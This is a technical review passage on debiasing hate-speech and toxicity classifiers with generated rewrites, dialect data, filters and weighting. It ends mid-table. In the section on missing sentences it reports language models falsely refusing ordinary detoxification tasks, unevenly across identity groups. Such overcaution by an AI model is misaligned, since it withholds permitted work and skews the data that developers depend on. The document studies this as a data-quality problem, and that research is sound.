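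Iftimie and Zinn then added adversarial training, which tries to remove information about dialect from the classifier's internal representation. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) had applied this idea to the same problem, arguing that a classifier can exaggerate the link between dialect and abuse even when every label is correct. In one version, training alternates between improving a second model, which guesses the dialect from that representation, and minimising

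$$\alpha\, L_{\text{label}} + (1-\alpha)\, L_{\text{dialect}}$$

where $L_{\text{label}}$ is the classifier's average penalty for predicting the wrong label, and $L_{\text{dialect}}$ grows as the second model's guesses move away from 50–50. Iftimie and Zinn set $\alpha$ to 0.05, which puts most of the weight on hiding the dialect.

Balancing helped only in combination with adversarial training. With the equal mix, two versions of adversarial training lowered the total gap from 0.307 to between 0.247 and 0.258. With the original mix, the gap stayed close to where it started, between 0.288 and 0.312.

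Even that improvement was mixed. False "abusive" labels on African American English fell from 10.7% to 8.6%, but false "hateful" labels rose from 1.5% to at least 3.4%. The classifiers also wrongly flagged more white-aligned tweets, which narrows the gap without reducing errors on African American English. When the researchers merged the four labels into two, the total gap hardly changed with one version and grew with the other.

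### Writing dialect versions of existing sentences

A language model could instead rewrite labelled sentences in African American English and keep their labels. For example, "I was going to call you later" becomes "I was finna call you later", and both are harmless. Because people labelled the mainstream version, their reaction to the dialect could not affect the label.

The developer would need to rewrite toxic sentences too, or the classifier could learn to use the dialect as a sign that a text is harmless. The new sentences wouldn't correct the wrong labels on real tweets, so it makes sense to fix those as well.

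There is little direct evidence for this approach in hate-speech detection. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reviews related work on other language tasks, where training on dialect examples can make models less accurate on mainstream English. It also cites evidence that tests built by translating mainstream sentences into dialect underestimate the problems that real dialect causes. A classifier could similarly learn that a language model's imitation of the dialect is harmless and still flag what real speakers write.

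### How well language models write the dialect

Language models are trained on little African American English. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, searched 12 collections of training text and found it in at most 0.18% of documents, and often far fewer. Of 16 automatic filters that developers use to select training text, 13 were more likely to remove this dialect than white mainstream English.

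Some of the remaining text in the dialect is not authentic. Three native speakers judged documents from C4, a widely used collection of web text, and thought 51% of those containing features of the dialect were unlikely to come from a native speaker. Some were posts in which companies had imitated the dialect.

*Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (Dunlap and McCoy, 2026) compares real tweets with tweets that three models were asked to write in the dialect. The table shows how many times each feature appeared per 10,000 sentences.

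| Feature | Example | Real tweets | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habitual "be" | "He be doing too much" | 44 | 88 | 4 | 36 |
| "Ain't" | "I ain't doing all that" | 242 | 116 | 881 | 202 |
| Multiple negatives | "I don't never have no problems" | 250 | 205 | 267 | 72 |
| Missing "is" or "are" | "Your mama a weight-lifter" | 255 | 255 | 254 | 98 |
| "Done" for completed actions | "I done lost my wallet" | 14 | 3 | 66 | 13 |

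Small differences in the table may come from errors in the programs that counted the features. The program for habitual "be" was 99% accurate on a small sample, but the feature appears in fewer than 1% of sentences, so many of the program's matches could still be false. Such errors can't explain Llama's heavy use of "ain't", because that difference is much too large.

A model can also use a dialect feature as often as people do, but in different grammatical contexts. People used habitual "be" after "he" and "she", but the models never did in their tweets. When Dunlap and McCoy asked the models for life stories instead of tweets, they often produced stereotypes, such as absent fathers, gangs and basketball as an escape. The tweets mostly avoided stereotyped topics, so a developer would do better to ask for short posts.

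*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* tested whether models continue in the dialect when a text begins in it. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of six open models preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room". Across the full set of tweets, mainstream continuations were more predictable for all six. Results varied more when the models had to choose between two continuations. Phi-4 chose the mainstream version 59.9% of the time, while Gemma 3 chose the dialect 63.4% of the time.

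The same study offers a possible remedy, activation steering. It calculates the average difference between a model's internal states for dialect and mainstream versions of the same tweets, then adds that difference to the internal states while the model writes. Three native speakers on the research team compared 200 pairs of steered and ordinary continuations without knowing which was which. They found the steered version closer to the original writer's dialect in 73.0% of judgments and the ordinary version in 9.8%. They called 35.2% of the ordinary continuations exaggerated, compared with 5.1% of the steered ones. Steering requires access to the model's internals, and the study did not train a classifier on the steered text.

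Relabelling needs translation out of the dialect, which may already work better. The researchers had Gemini 3 Flash translate 17,495 tweets into mainstream English and back again. Its safety filter blocked only ten, although it would probably block more from a set of toxic tweets. The back-translations were very similar in meaning to the original tweets by an automatic measure. The three speakers also checked whether the meaning had survived in 2,000 examples. All three gave the same answer for 91.3% of them, which measures their agreement with one another and not how often they approved of the translation.

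A developer who uses a current model to relabel tweets should still have it label the mainstream English translations rather than the originals. The six open models gave different sentiment labels to the dialect and mainstream versions of 15% to 53% of the tweets. Some of these differences came from general inconsistency, since the worst two models also often gave different labels to two dialect versions of the same tweet. But when the two dialect versions received the same label, the mainstream version received a different one 13% to 48% of the time.

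### Dialect and the writer's race

Dialect predicts the racial make-up of a neighbourhood better than it predicts one writer's race. In Los Angeles, Dorn and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between the strength of the dialect in tweets and the Black share of the local population. For individual authors, Sap and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.21 between the dialect detector's estimate and whether the author identified as African American. Other communities have adopted some features of the dialect, so a classifier biased against the dialect can also penalise writers who are not Black.

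The dialect detector is another source of error. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey of the field, calls recognising dialect from written text "tricky and contended". Sap, Zhou, Iftimie and their co-authors all used the same detector, which was trained on tweets. When Deas and colleagues applied it to web pages, human judges found features of African American English in only 23% of the documents it had rated at least 90% likely to contain the dialect. Many of the documents it picked out were lists of search terms and names of artists such as Lil Wayne.

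Reducing dialect bias can leave racial bias in place. In the experiments of Zhou and colleagues, DataMaps-Hard cut false positives on African American English from 16.8% to 13.7%, yet Black authors went from being flagged 1.74 times as often as white authors to 1.84 times as often. To check whether a classifier treats Black writers fairly, a developer needs reliably labeled posts from people who have stated their race.

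## Checking the generated sentences before training

A generated sentence may have the wrong label, keep a reference to a group that the rewrite should have removed, change the original's meaning, or repeat a stereotype. Other sentences are missing because the generator refused to write them. Each fault needs its own check, and some checks can restore the bias that the new sentences were meant to reduce.

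### Wrong labels

Assuming that every edit worked as intended is the easiest way to label rewrites, but it is risky. In tests by Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues, 42% of the rewrites that ChatGPT produced to flip a hate-speech label kept the original label. Using the existing classifier to label the rewrites isn't much safer, because it relies on the same cues that the rewrites are meant to stop it relying on. For example, it could easily label "This movie is supposed to be great" positive because of the word "great".

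The method in *Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals* uses a second classifier, $h$, that looks at both versions. Its inputs are the original text $x$ with its label $y$, the rewrite $x'$, and the existing classifier's predictions for both texts. Its output is a label for the rewrite:

$$y' = h(x, x', y, f(x), f(x'))$$

Seeing the two texts together lets it learn which edits change a label, such as adding "supposed to be".

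People label a small number of rewrites to train it, and the method chooses rewrites about which $h$ is unsure. A program runs $h$ several times with random parts of the network switched off. If $p_t$ is the probability from run $t$, $\bar{p}$ is the average over $T$ runs, and $H$ measures uncertainty in bits, the score for a rewrite is

$$H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(p_t)$$

The score is 0.71 if half the runs give a 95% chance of "positive" and the other half give 5%, but it is zero if every run gives 50%. The method therefore favours sentences where the runs make confident but conflicting predictions, which a human label is likely to settle, over sentences that are ambiguous.

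In one experiment, the researchers trained a sentiment classifier with 1,000 rewritten film-review sentences, of which people had labelled only 100. The table shows its error rate on other rewrites, averaged over eight types of edit.

| Rewrites used in training | Error rate |
|---|---|
| None | 19.2% |
| 100 with human labels, 900 with assumed labels | 7.3% |
| 100 with human labels, 900 labelled by the existing classifier | 6.9% |
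| 100 with human labels only | 5.0% |
| 100 with human labels, 900 labelled by the pair classifier | 1.9% |

Discarding the 900 unlabelled rewrites worked better than using badly guessed labels for them. Labelling them with the pair classifier made them worth keeping, but only for the kinds of edit it had been trained on. When the researchers trained both classifiers without one type of edit, the error rate on that type averaged 9.4%. They tested the method on sentiment and on matching questions, not on identity swaps. A developer would probably need to label about a hundred identity swaps first, including some like "That's so gay" where the swap changes the correct label.

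A language model can also judge the labels. In *Truth or Twist?*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) compared 15 judge models with 90 people on rewrites of news, film reviews and logical inferences. The judges whose judgements came closest to people's were from a different model family than the generator and had no extra training on the dataset. Judges with that training were usually the most accurate on the original task, but often among the worst at recognising when a rewrite had successfully changed the label.

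Even the best judges' estimates of the share of successful flips differed from people's by about 23 percentage points on average. In one test on film-review sentences, people found that 42% of 45 sampled rewrites by Llama 3 70B had changed label. When the model judged its own rewrites, the share was about 86%. The study did not include hate speech, where people disagree about labels more often.

### When the filter has the same bias

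Many developers discard generated posts whose labels conflict with the predictions of a classifier trained on their real data. Casula and Tonelli (2023) filtered GPT-2 posts this way in *Generation-Based Data Augmentation for Offensive Language Detection* and found that adding the remaining posts unpredictably affected how strongly particular words were tied to the offensive label.

A biased filter can recreate the bias in a balanced set. Suppose a generator writes 1,000 harmless and 1,000 hateful posts about each of two groups, all correctly labeled. The filter flags as hateful 40% of the harmless posts about gay people and 10% of those about straight people. It misses 5% of the hateful posts about gay people and 20% of those about straight people.

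| Posts about | Harmless posts kept | Hateful posts kept | Hateful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gay people | 600 | 950 | 61% |
| Straight people | 900 | 800 | 47% |

Both groups started at 50%. The filter discarded 400 harmless posts about gay people. They are the most useful posts for training the classifier, because it already classifies the other 600 correctly.

A filter might also discard posts that angrily condemn abuse. *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities* (Jin, Wanner and Koya, 2024) found that industrial and academic hate speech detectors often confused negative emotion with hate.

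Using several filters helps only if they have different biases. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested four filters for training data and three guardrails (models that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs). The guardrails came from organisations on three continents, but all of them flagged sentences about transgender people more often than sentences about cisgender people, as the table shows.

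| Guardrail | Cisgender | Transgender |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 21.5% | 38.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% |

These rates are high because the sentences came from a pool that at least one of the four filters had already flagged. The sentences were ordinary web text, so differences in content may explain part of the gap. But a majority vote among these three would probably remove more sentences about transgender people. Two people who reviewed a sample of 500 sentences would have kept 88.5% of what the filters had flagged, although the sample was chosen to include many cases where the systems disagreed.

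Zhang and colleagues warn that even with six judges, reclaimed slurs, quotations and replies that challenge hate speech remain hard to label.

A developer can avoid the problem by having people review the disagreements before the program discards anything. If the classifier labels a post hateful but a person confirms that it is harmless, the post is unusually valuable for training.

### Leftover references to a group

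After an identity swap, a text may still contain a pronoun, name or less obvious clue that points to the original group. A keyword search catches leftover pronouns but few of the other clues, so Fryer and colleagues asked their raters whether a rewrite still referred to that group implicitly.

*Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026) describes a two-step version of this check for generated texts that were not supposed to mention a particular group. A program first removes any text containing the group's name. A language model then looks for indirect references in the rest. The table shows how many of 6,653 short creative texts each step removed. Llama 8B wrote the texts in the first three rows, and Mistral 7B wrote those in the last.

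| Attribute | Removed by keyword | Removed by language model |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 168 | 896 |
| Race | 381 | 261 |
| Religion | 247 | 600 |
| Gender (Mistral) | 1,060 | 2,354 |

For gender and religion, the keyword search found less than a third of the sentences that the two steps removed in total. The language model also removed refusals and disclaimers, so these figures overstate the number of hidden references.

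The check has to cover what a generated sentence should contain as well as what should be gone. A sentence rewritten to replace a woman with a man should refer to the man, contain no leftover reference to the woman he replaced, and keep the same race and religion. A sentence rewritten to flip its label should still name the original group. It's safer to ask the judge which groups the text refers to, without giving it the intended answer, than to ask whether the swap succeeded.

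### Changed meaning and odd combinations

Some swaps are grammatical but make little sense or turn a specific attack into a different one. The likelihood filter of Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues, which keeps a swap only if GPT-2 finds it at least as likely as the original, is meant to catch these. It calculates a sentence's log-likelihood from the probability of each word given the words before it:

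$$\log P(x) = \sum_i \log P(x_i \mid x_0, \ldots, x_{i-1})$$

The team tried replacing identity terms in about two million Gab posts with others from a list of 77. In 2.9% of the posts, no other term was more likely than the original, so the filter would normally reject every swap. One such post accused women of lying about rape. Annotators who saw 500 of these posts with the term hidden picked the original from four choices 75% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The filter was therefore finding posts with content tied to a particular group.

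The filter rejects swaps that make a sentence less likely under GPT-2, so if changing "Sikh" to "Christian" makes a sentence more likely, the filter will reject changing it back. Terms to which GPT-2 assigns low probability, often the names of small groups, would therefore gain few new sentences. This matters less in the original method, which uses the swaps only to penalise unequal scores. A developer who adds the swapped sentences as labelled data could accept small drops in likelihood, although that needs testing.

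The filter also relies on GPT-2's stereotypes. GPT-2 may assign a higher probability to a sentence about terrorism when "Muslim" replaces "Christian", so the filter would keep the swap.

The likelihood filter's benefits were also uneven. On the Stormfront data, replacing identity terms with random words gave a slightly smaller spread in false positive rates than the filter did (1.6 against 2.0). On Gab, masking the terms did almost as well as the filter (2.5 against 2.4). The filter had a clearer advantage in F1, which was 1.4 points higher than with random words on Stormfront and 2.1 points higher than with masking on Gab.

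Parihar and colleagues instead drop the 30% of rewritten sentences with the highest uncertainty. For each sentence, a language model produces several rephrasings, and a program groups those that imply one another. If $p_j$ is the total probability of group $j$ and there are $C$ groups, the uncertainty, called semantic entropy, is

$$-\frac{1}{C}\sum_{j=1}^{C}\log p_j$$

If all the rephrasings have the same meaning, the score is zero. If they split evenly between two meanings, it is 0.69.

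The filter removes text that the model predicts poorly, but it does not check for wrong labels or stereotypes. It would probably keep a fluent cliché about women and might remove an accurate sentence about an unusual situation. The researchers compared cut-offs of 20%, 30% and 40% but never ran the method without a filter, so their results do not show whether filtering helped. When they trained the debiased language models to classify occupations in Bias in Bios, the gender gap was about the same as with plain word swaps.

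### Stereotypes

The checks above can miss faults that are visible only across many sentences. "The Muslim family walked home from the mosque" is harmless and correctly labelled, but if most of the generated sentences about Muslims mention mosques, the classifier may learn that "Muslim" is harmless only in that setting.

Pointwise mutual information, which Casula and Tonelli used to find words associated with offensive text, can also find words associated with a group:

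$$\text{PMI}(w, g) = \log_2 \frac{P(w \mid g)}{P(w)}$$

Here $P(w \mid g)$ is the share of sentences about group $g$ that contain word $w$, and $P(w)$ is the share of all sentences that do. If "mosque" appears in 30% of the sentences about Muslims and 2% of all sentences, the score is 3.9. Some association is natural, so the score is most useful when compared with the score in real harmless posts about the same group. A much higher score in the generated set suggests that the generator is producing repetitive sentences.

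The hidden-word test from the Gab experiment would also work on generated sentences. If people can guess the hidden group far more often in generated sentences than in real ones, the prompt should specify a wider range of subjects.

### Sentences missing because of refusals

A developer has to compare the number of sentences requested with the number received for each group and label, because checks on the finished sentences cannot detect any that the generator refused to write.

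Im, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, asked nine language models to detoxify about 47,000 English texts while preserving their meaning, a task similar to turning a hateful sentence into a harmless one. The models refused between about 3% and 32% of the texts, depending on the model and dataset. The refused texts were generally more toxic than average, so more abusive texts were less likely to get a harmless counterpart.

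The team measured whether refusals were concentrated on certain groups with the ratio

$$R_c = \frac{\text{share of refused texts about group } c}{\text{share of all texts about group } c}$$

A group's refusal rate is approximately its ratio multiplied by the overall refusal rate. Suppose a developer has 1,000 hateful texts about each type of identity and asks a language model for one harmless rewrite of each, and the model refuses 20% of the requests overall. The last column shows the share of texts that would be hateful after the developer adds the rewrites to the originals.

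| Identity attacked | Ratio | Refused | Rewrites received | Hateful share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | 1.63 | 33% | 674 | 60% |
| Religion | 1.49 | 30% | 702 | 59% |
| Race or ethnicity | about 1.15 | 23% | 770 | 56% |
| Gender or sex | 0.81 | 16% | 838 | 54% |

Without refusals, every row would be 50%. Words for nationality and religion would therefore remain stronger signs of hate than words for gender, even though the developer requested the same number of rewrites for each. If a generator instead refuses to write hateful posts, the group's name becomes a sign that a text is harmless, and the classifier may miss more abuse. In two of the setups that Casula and Tonelli tested, only about 300 of the 50,000 hateful posts requested passed their filter, though they don't say how many of the rest were refusals.

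The refusal study used older models, and its figures include replies that detoxified the text but added a lecture. A developer could keep many of those replies by deleting the lecture. Another language model, Phi-4, identified the refusals and agreed with the human consensus on 87% of 200 outputs.

A second generator may fill some of the gaps, because the models refused different things. For texts about sexual orientation, the ratio was 1.43 for GPT-4o mini but 0.70 for Mixtral. People can write the rest. Dropping the hateful originals that have no rewrite would restore the balance, but it would also remove some of the most serious abuse from the training data.

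### A human audit

Automatic checks need a human audit to show how many faults they leave behind. Suppose a developer draws 200 sentences at random from a set of 10,000, and reviewers find faults in 20. The estimated fault rate is 10%, with a 95% margin of error of

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.10 \times 0.90}{200}} \approx 0.042$$

or about 4 percentage points. The full set therefore probably contains between 600 and 1,400 faulty sentences.

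That formula fails when the sample is small or has no faults. For 25 sentences without a fault, it gives a margin of zero. The Wilson interval, which Stranisci and colleagues used for their flag rates, gives a more sensible range of 0% to 13%. For the sample of 200, the range is 6.6% to 14.9%.

An acceptable overall fault rate can hide a high rate for one group. If the 200 sentences cover eight groups equally and eight of the 20 faults concern one group, that group's fault rate is 8 in 25, or 32%, with a Wilson interval of 17% to 52%. This justifies checking another hundred sentences about that group before training.

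Two people should review each sentence independently. Raw agreement between them can be misleading when most answers are the same, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The two annotators in the guardrail study agreed on 85% of the sentences, but their kappa was only 0.46, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 72%. The two people who checked for refusals agreed on 94.5% and had a kappa of 0.88. Whether a reply is a refusal is an easier question than whether a text should be removed.

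The audit should also include discarded sentences. Suppose 10% of 1,000 generated sentences are faulty, and an automatic judge rejects 80% of the faulty ones and 10% of the good ones. It discards 80 faulty sentences and 90 good ones. The fault rate in the remaining set falls to 2.4%, but more than half of the discarded sentences were good. If most of those 90 good sentences are about one group, the filter has added a new bias to the training data.

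### Fixing, relabelling or dropping

The right response depends on whether the sentence is still useful and whether its correct label is clear.

| Fault | Usual response |
|---|---|
| Wrong label, but the correct one is clear | Relabel |
| Reviewers cannot agree on the label | Drop |
| Leftover name or pronoun | Fix, then check the label again |
| Swap that changed the topic or invented a fact | Drop, or keep as a new sentence if its label is right |
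| Stereotype | Drop, and change the prompt |
| Refusal | Drop, and request the sentence elsewhere |

Relabelling failed sentences keeps more data than dropping them but can leave the labels unbalanced. Suppose a generator tries to turn 1,000 hateful sentences about women into harmless ones and fails on 140. If the developer relabels the failures as hateful, the set has 1,140 hateful and 860 harmless sentences, so 57% are hateful. Dropping the failures gives 54%, and replacing them with successful rewrites gives 50%. Replacement is worth the extra work for a classifier that already over-flags sentences about women.

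When many faults have the same cause, correcting the prompt and generating the batch again usually takes less work than repairing sentences one by one. A fresh random sample from the new batch then needs to be checked, because the corrected prompt can easily introduce new faults.

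## Training on the new data and weighing fairness against accuracy

Once the generated sentences pass their checks, a developer has to decide how many to use, how much weight to give each one, and how to test the resulting classifier. Poor choices can cancel the benefit of good sentences or make a useless method look successful.

### The share and weight of generated text

Adding sentences usually changes how common toxic text is in the training data. Suppose a developer has 10,000 real comments, 1,000 of them toxic, and adds 2,000 toxic and 2,000 harmless generated ones. The toxic share rises from 10% to 21%, so the classifier learns to expect more toxicity and scores most texts higher. If $\pi$ is the real share and $\pi'$ the share in training, the corrected odds that a text is toxic are

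$$\text{odds}_{\text{real}} = \text{odds}_{\text{model}} \times \frac{\pi/(1-\pi)}{\pi'/(1-\pi')}$$

In this example, a score of 0.50 corresponds to a 0.29 probability that a comment is toxic, so a website that used to flag comments at 0.50 should now flag them at 0.71. A developer who keeps the old threshold could blame the generated sentences for false positives that come from the changed mix of toxic and harmless sentences. The correction is exact only if the generated toxic and harmless sentences each resemble real ones of the same kind.

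Another option is to give each generated sentence a weight $w$ below 1, so that training minimises

$$\sum_{\text{real}} \ell + w \sum_{\text{generated}} \ell$$

where $\ell$ is the penalty for a wrong prediction. With $w = 0.25$, the 4,000 new sentences count as 1,000 and the toxic share is 14%. The classifier still sees all their variety, but the generator's habits and mistakes have less influence.

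No single share of synthetic data works best everywhere. Flips made up a quarter of Sen and colleagues' sexism training data, while Casula and Tonelli added 30,000 synthetic posts to 1,000 real ones. It makes sense to try several shares and choose between them on human-written validation data. Each run should have the same number of training updates, because otherwise a larger dataset means longer training.

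### Keeping pairs together

When filtering the data, the developer should keep each rewrite together with its original. If a filter discards the harmless text in a label-flipped pair, the toxic text remains and the identity term is again a sign of toxicity. The developer should replace the discarded text or drop the toxic one too.

Putting both halves in the same training batch may also help. Take a linear classifier, with $\phi(x)$ again counting the words in text $x$. If the classifier gives a toxic original $x$ the toxicity probability $p$ and its harmless rewrite $x'$ the probability $p'$, one training step on the pair changes the weights in proportion to

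$$(1-p)\,\phi(x) - p'\,\phi(x')$$

When the original and its rewrite are in the same batch and both probabilities are 0.5, the changes to the shared words' weights cancel, and only the words that differ get new weights. In separate batches, the original would first raise the weight of every word it contains, including "women", and the rewrite would later lower the weights of the shared words. These changes largely even out over a long training run, so the benefit of using the same batch is probably steadier training. A penalty for unequal scores, like that of Garg and colleagues, needs both versions at once.

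The safe way to divide the data into training and test sets is to set aside the test texts first and generate rewrites only from the rest. Otherwise, an original could end up in the training set and its rewrite in the test set, and the classifier would be tested on a text much like one it had trained on. The main test set should contain only human-written text, since a classifier can learn a generator's style and then do well on more text in that style.

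### A result that depends on its test set

*LLM-Guided Synthetic Augmentation (LGSA) for Mitigating Bias in AI Systems* reports that a language model's rewrites improved both accuracy and fairness. GPT-4 changed the gender in short artificial sentences from the Winogender Schemas, a dataset written to test gender bias. The "gap" below is the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between sentences about men and sentences about women.

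| Training data | Accuracy | Men | Women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original sentences | 96.7% | 98.6% | 91.3% | 7.2 |
| With plain word swaps | 95.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% | 0.7 |
| With GPT-4's rewrites | 99.1% | 98.1% | 100.0% | 1.9 |

The classifier had to decide whether a sentence mentions "cash". A keyword search would be right every time and have no gender gap, so the experiment is weak evidence about tasks such as hate speech detection or hiring, where the right answer depends on meaning.

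The paper does not give the size of the test set. The smallest one that fits the first row has 92 sentences, though a larger one with the same proportions would also fit. With 92 sentences, the classifier would have made one error on the 69 about men and two on the 23 about women. The 95% interval for its accuracy on women would then run from 73% to 98%, and the whole 7.2-point gap could be due to chance.

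The rows also seem to come from different test sets. For the overall accuracy to be consistent with the accuracies for men and women, about three quarters of the test sentences in the first row must be about men, compared with slightly under half in the last. In the middle row, at least 85% must be about women. Most likely, the researchers split each dataset after adding the new sentences, so the second and third classifiers were tested on data that included swaps or rewrites. The right procedure, which the paper gives in its general description of the method, is to fix the split before adding sentences.

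The rewrites were better than the swaps. For example, a plain swap had groomsmen zip up a man's wedding dress, while the rewrite had them fasten his tie. It is still unclear whether this improvement helps a classifier.

### Why accuracy can fall

Suppose that 50 posts in a test set of 10,000 mention a group and are otherwise ambiguous, and that 30 of them are toxic. A biased classifier flags all 50 and gets 30 right. A classifier that ignores the group's name flags none and gets 20 right. It makes 20 fewer false positives but misses 30 more toxic posts, so it makes ten more errors in total and its accuracy is 0.1 percentage points lower.

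Accuracy falls slightly because the group's name did help to predict the label in this data. The drop is small enough to overlook, even though the classifier now handles every post that names the group in a different way. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of both the benefit and the harm of training on the new data.

Some of the loss may come from wrong labels. If annotators mislabelled five harmless posts as toxic, only 25 of the 50 are toxic and the two classifiers are equally accurate.

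On data from another source, the same change can raise accuracy. If $n$ of $N$ posts are ambiguous in this way and a share $q$ of them is toxic, switching from flagging all to flagging none changes accuracy by

$$\frac{n(1-2q)}{N}$$

At $q = 0.6$, this is the loss of 0.1 points. On a website where only 10 of the 50 posts are toxic, it is a gain of 0.3 points.

This is why accuracy rose for Tokpo and Calders, who trained on deliberately skewed data and tested on balanced data. Their result is evidence that swaps remove a shortcut, but it does not show that accuracy would also rise on a test set with the same imbalance as the training data.

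### Correcting several classifiers at once

Developers often cannot retrain a commercial classifier, but they can train a small model on its scores. Sturman and colleagues did this with three existing classifiers, the public model Detoxify and two proprietary ones. The method has five steps:

1. The three classifiers turn each text into 34 scores for attributes such as "insult", "identity attack" and "sensitive topic".
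2. A random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees, learns to predict hate, toxicity, sexual content and violence from those scores. This first forest is the baseline.
3. PaLM, a Google language model, rewrites texts that mention a group so that they mention other groups of the same kind. "My Muslim friend went to mosque" can become "My Hindu friend went to temple".
4. A program measures the baseline's average score for each group, separately for safe and unsafe texts, and draws more training examples from the groups with the worst results.
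5. A new forest trains on this rebalanced set.

The forest's input is 34 scores rather than the words themselves, so it can learn how much weight to give each score but not that "Black" is harmless. On safe texts, the "identity attack" score was too high for Black people, and the "sensitive topic" score was too high for both Black and white people. Together, these two scores accounted for 71.5% of the baseline's feature importance for hate. The new forest gave them less weight and gave more to less biased scores.

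The table shows changes from the baseline. The precision-recall area summarises how precise a classifier is as it catches more harmful texts. The counterfactual test set contains versions of each text for different groups, and the last column shows the average variance of the scores across these versions.

| Harm | Precision-recall area, original test | Precision-recall area, counterfactual test | Counterfactual variance |
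|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | −1.8% | +13.9% | −66.2% |
| Violence | −0.1% | +12.8% | −61.9% |

The paper's text gives slightly different gains on the counterfactual test, 13.71% for hate and 10.99% for violence. Variance is a squared quantity, so the 66% reduction means that the typical difference between versions fell by about 42%.

In the examples the paper shows, the scores improved for both harmless and hateful text. The hate score for a question about supporting someone who is coming out as gay fell from 0.50 to 0.02. The score for a request to write a threatening letter to Latinos rose from 0.11 to 0.94.

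The weights mattered a great deal. When the rebalanced safe examples had a weight of 0.01, the variance on safe texts was apparently about 21 times the baseline's. It was still almost five times as high at a weight of 0.10, and fell below the baseline only at 0.50 (by 8%) and 1.00 (by 30%). A likely reason is that the unsafe examples outweighed the safe ones, so that scores typical of group mentions became signs of hate. On unsafe texts, the variance stayed above the baseline at every weight in the experiment, from 0.01 to 0.05. (The paper gives these results without units, but they include negative numbers, so they must be changes and are most likely percentages.)

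Some of PaLM's sample rewrites were poor examples to follow. One changed "white people" to "black people" in an insult but kept the phrase "one way ticket to africa", so the insult no longer meant the same thing. Another replaced "male" with "queer", treating "queer" as a gender.

The experiment does not separate the effect of the rewrites from that of the rebalancing, and it includes no comparison with word-list swaps. The test data also included text from language models, so part of the 14% gain may come from familiarity with PaLM's style. Sturman and colleagues warn that performance could drop sharply if every useful score has a similar bias, because the forest would then have no less biased score to use.

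### Editing gender in biographies

Avitan and colleagues generated new biographies without prompting a language model. An encoder turns a biography $s$ into a list of numbers, a function $f$ changes the part of those numbers that carries gender, and a second model turns the result back into text:

$$s' = \text{enc}^{-1}(f(\text{enc}(s)))$$

The researchers tried three versions of the function $f$. LEACE tries to erase gender. MiMiC shifts the numbers that represent men's biographies so that they have the same average and variance as those for women's, or the reverse. MiMiC+ pushes them further in the same direction. The researchers added the new texts to the originals and trained a classifier to predict 28 occupations. They measured the gender gap as the root mean square, across occupations, of the difference in true positive rates between men and women.

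| Training data | Accuracy | F1 | Gender gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original biographies | 86.4% | 79.6 | 14.3 |
| Originals without gender words | 85.3% | 77.8 | 11.2 |
| Originals and LEACE | 86.6% | 81.8 | 13.0 |
| Originals and MiMiC | 86.1% | 80.9 | 12.1 |
| Originals and MiMiC+ | 85.8% | 80.3 | 10.6 |

MiMiC+ cut the gap by about a quarter and lowered accuracy by 0.7 points. Deleting the gender words achieved 83% of that reduction and lowered accuracy by 1.1 points. Only MiMiC+ improved fairness more than deletion did, although the paper concludes that the new biographies did so in general.

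The generated biographies contained obvious stereotypes. When male doctors' biographies were rewritten as women's, "Dr." often became "Ms.", and one male lawyer with a varied practice became a female lawyer working on child custody. MiMiC+ exaggerated such stereotypes but produced the smallest gap. The new texts kept their occupation labels, so the classifier may have learned that a biography full of stereotypically female words can still belong to a lawyer.

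Converting biographies to numbers and back also lost information. A classifier trained only on biographies that had been converted without changing the gender was 81.5% accurate. The team did not try adding these biographies to the originals, which would have shown how much of the rise in F1 came just from having more text.

### Remedies that need no generated text

*Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) compared several remedies that need fewer resources, using Civil Comments. The table shows the results for BERT on comments about Black and white people. Lower figures are better for every measure except accuracy.

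| Remedy | Accuracy | Score change after a swap | Gap in false positives | Gap in misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.38% | 3.17 | 0.50 | 10.04 |
| Word swaps | 76.83% | 0.50 | 5.88 | 18.45 |
| Equal numbers of comments per group | 79.25% | 3.79 | 0.25 | 10.46 |
| Balanced groups and labels | 78.00% | 4.43 | 2.42 | 10.63 |
| More dropout | 78.53% | 3.43 | 0.78 | 10.82 |

Word swaps almost eliminated the effect of changing the group's name, but they widened both gaps in error rates. A developer who measured only swapped sentences would see the improvement but not the wider gaps. For gender, swaps narrowed the gap in misses from 11.98 to 7.57 points but reduced accuracy by 1.35 points. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, narrowed the same gap to 3.50 points without reducing accuracy.

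Wang and colleagues had more consistent success with penalizing the classifier for relying on identity terms. They used an explanation method to estimate how much each word contributed to a prediction, and during training they added the contribution of the identity terms to the ordinary penalty for errors. This reduced the gap in misses for race, gender and religion, usually with little loss of accuracy.

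Choosing real comments more carefully also works. When Ravuru and Srivastava retrained only BERT's last layer on balanced groups, accuracy in the worst group reached 71.8%, compared with 67.0% when they retrained the whole model, which takes more compute.

### The studies side by side

The table compares classifiers before and after each remedy. The studies use different data and measures, so the sizes of the changes are hard to compare between rows.

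| Study and remedy | Overall performance | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| **No new sentences** | | |
| Garg and colleagues, strongest penalty | AUC almost unchanged | Score change after a swap 0.140 → 0.002; gap in misses 0.082 → 0.112 |
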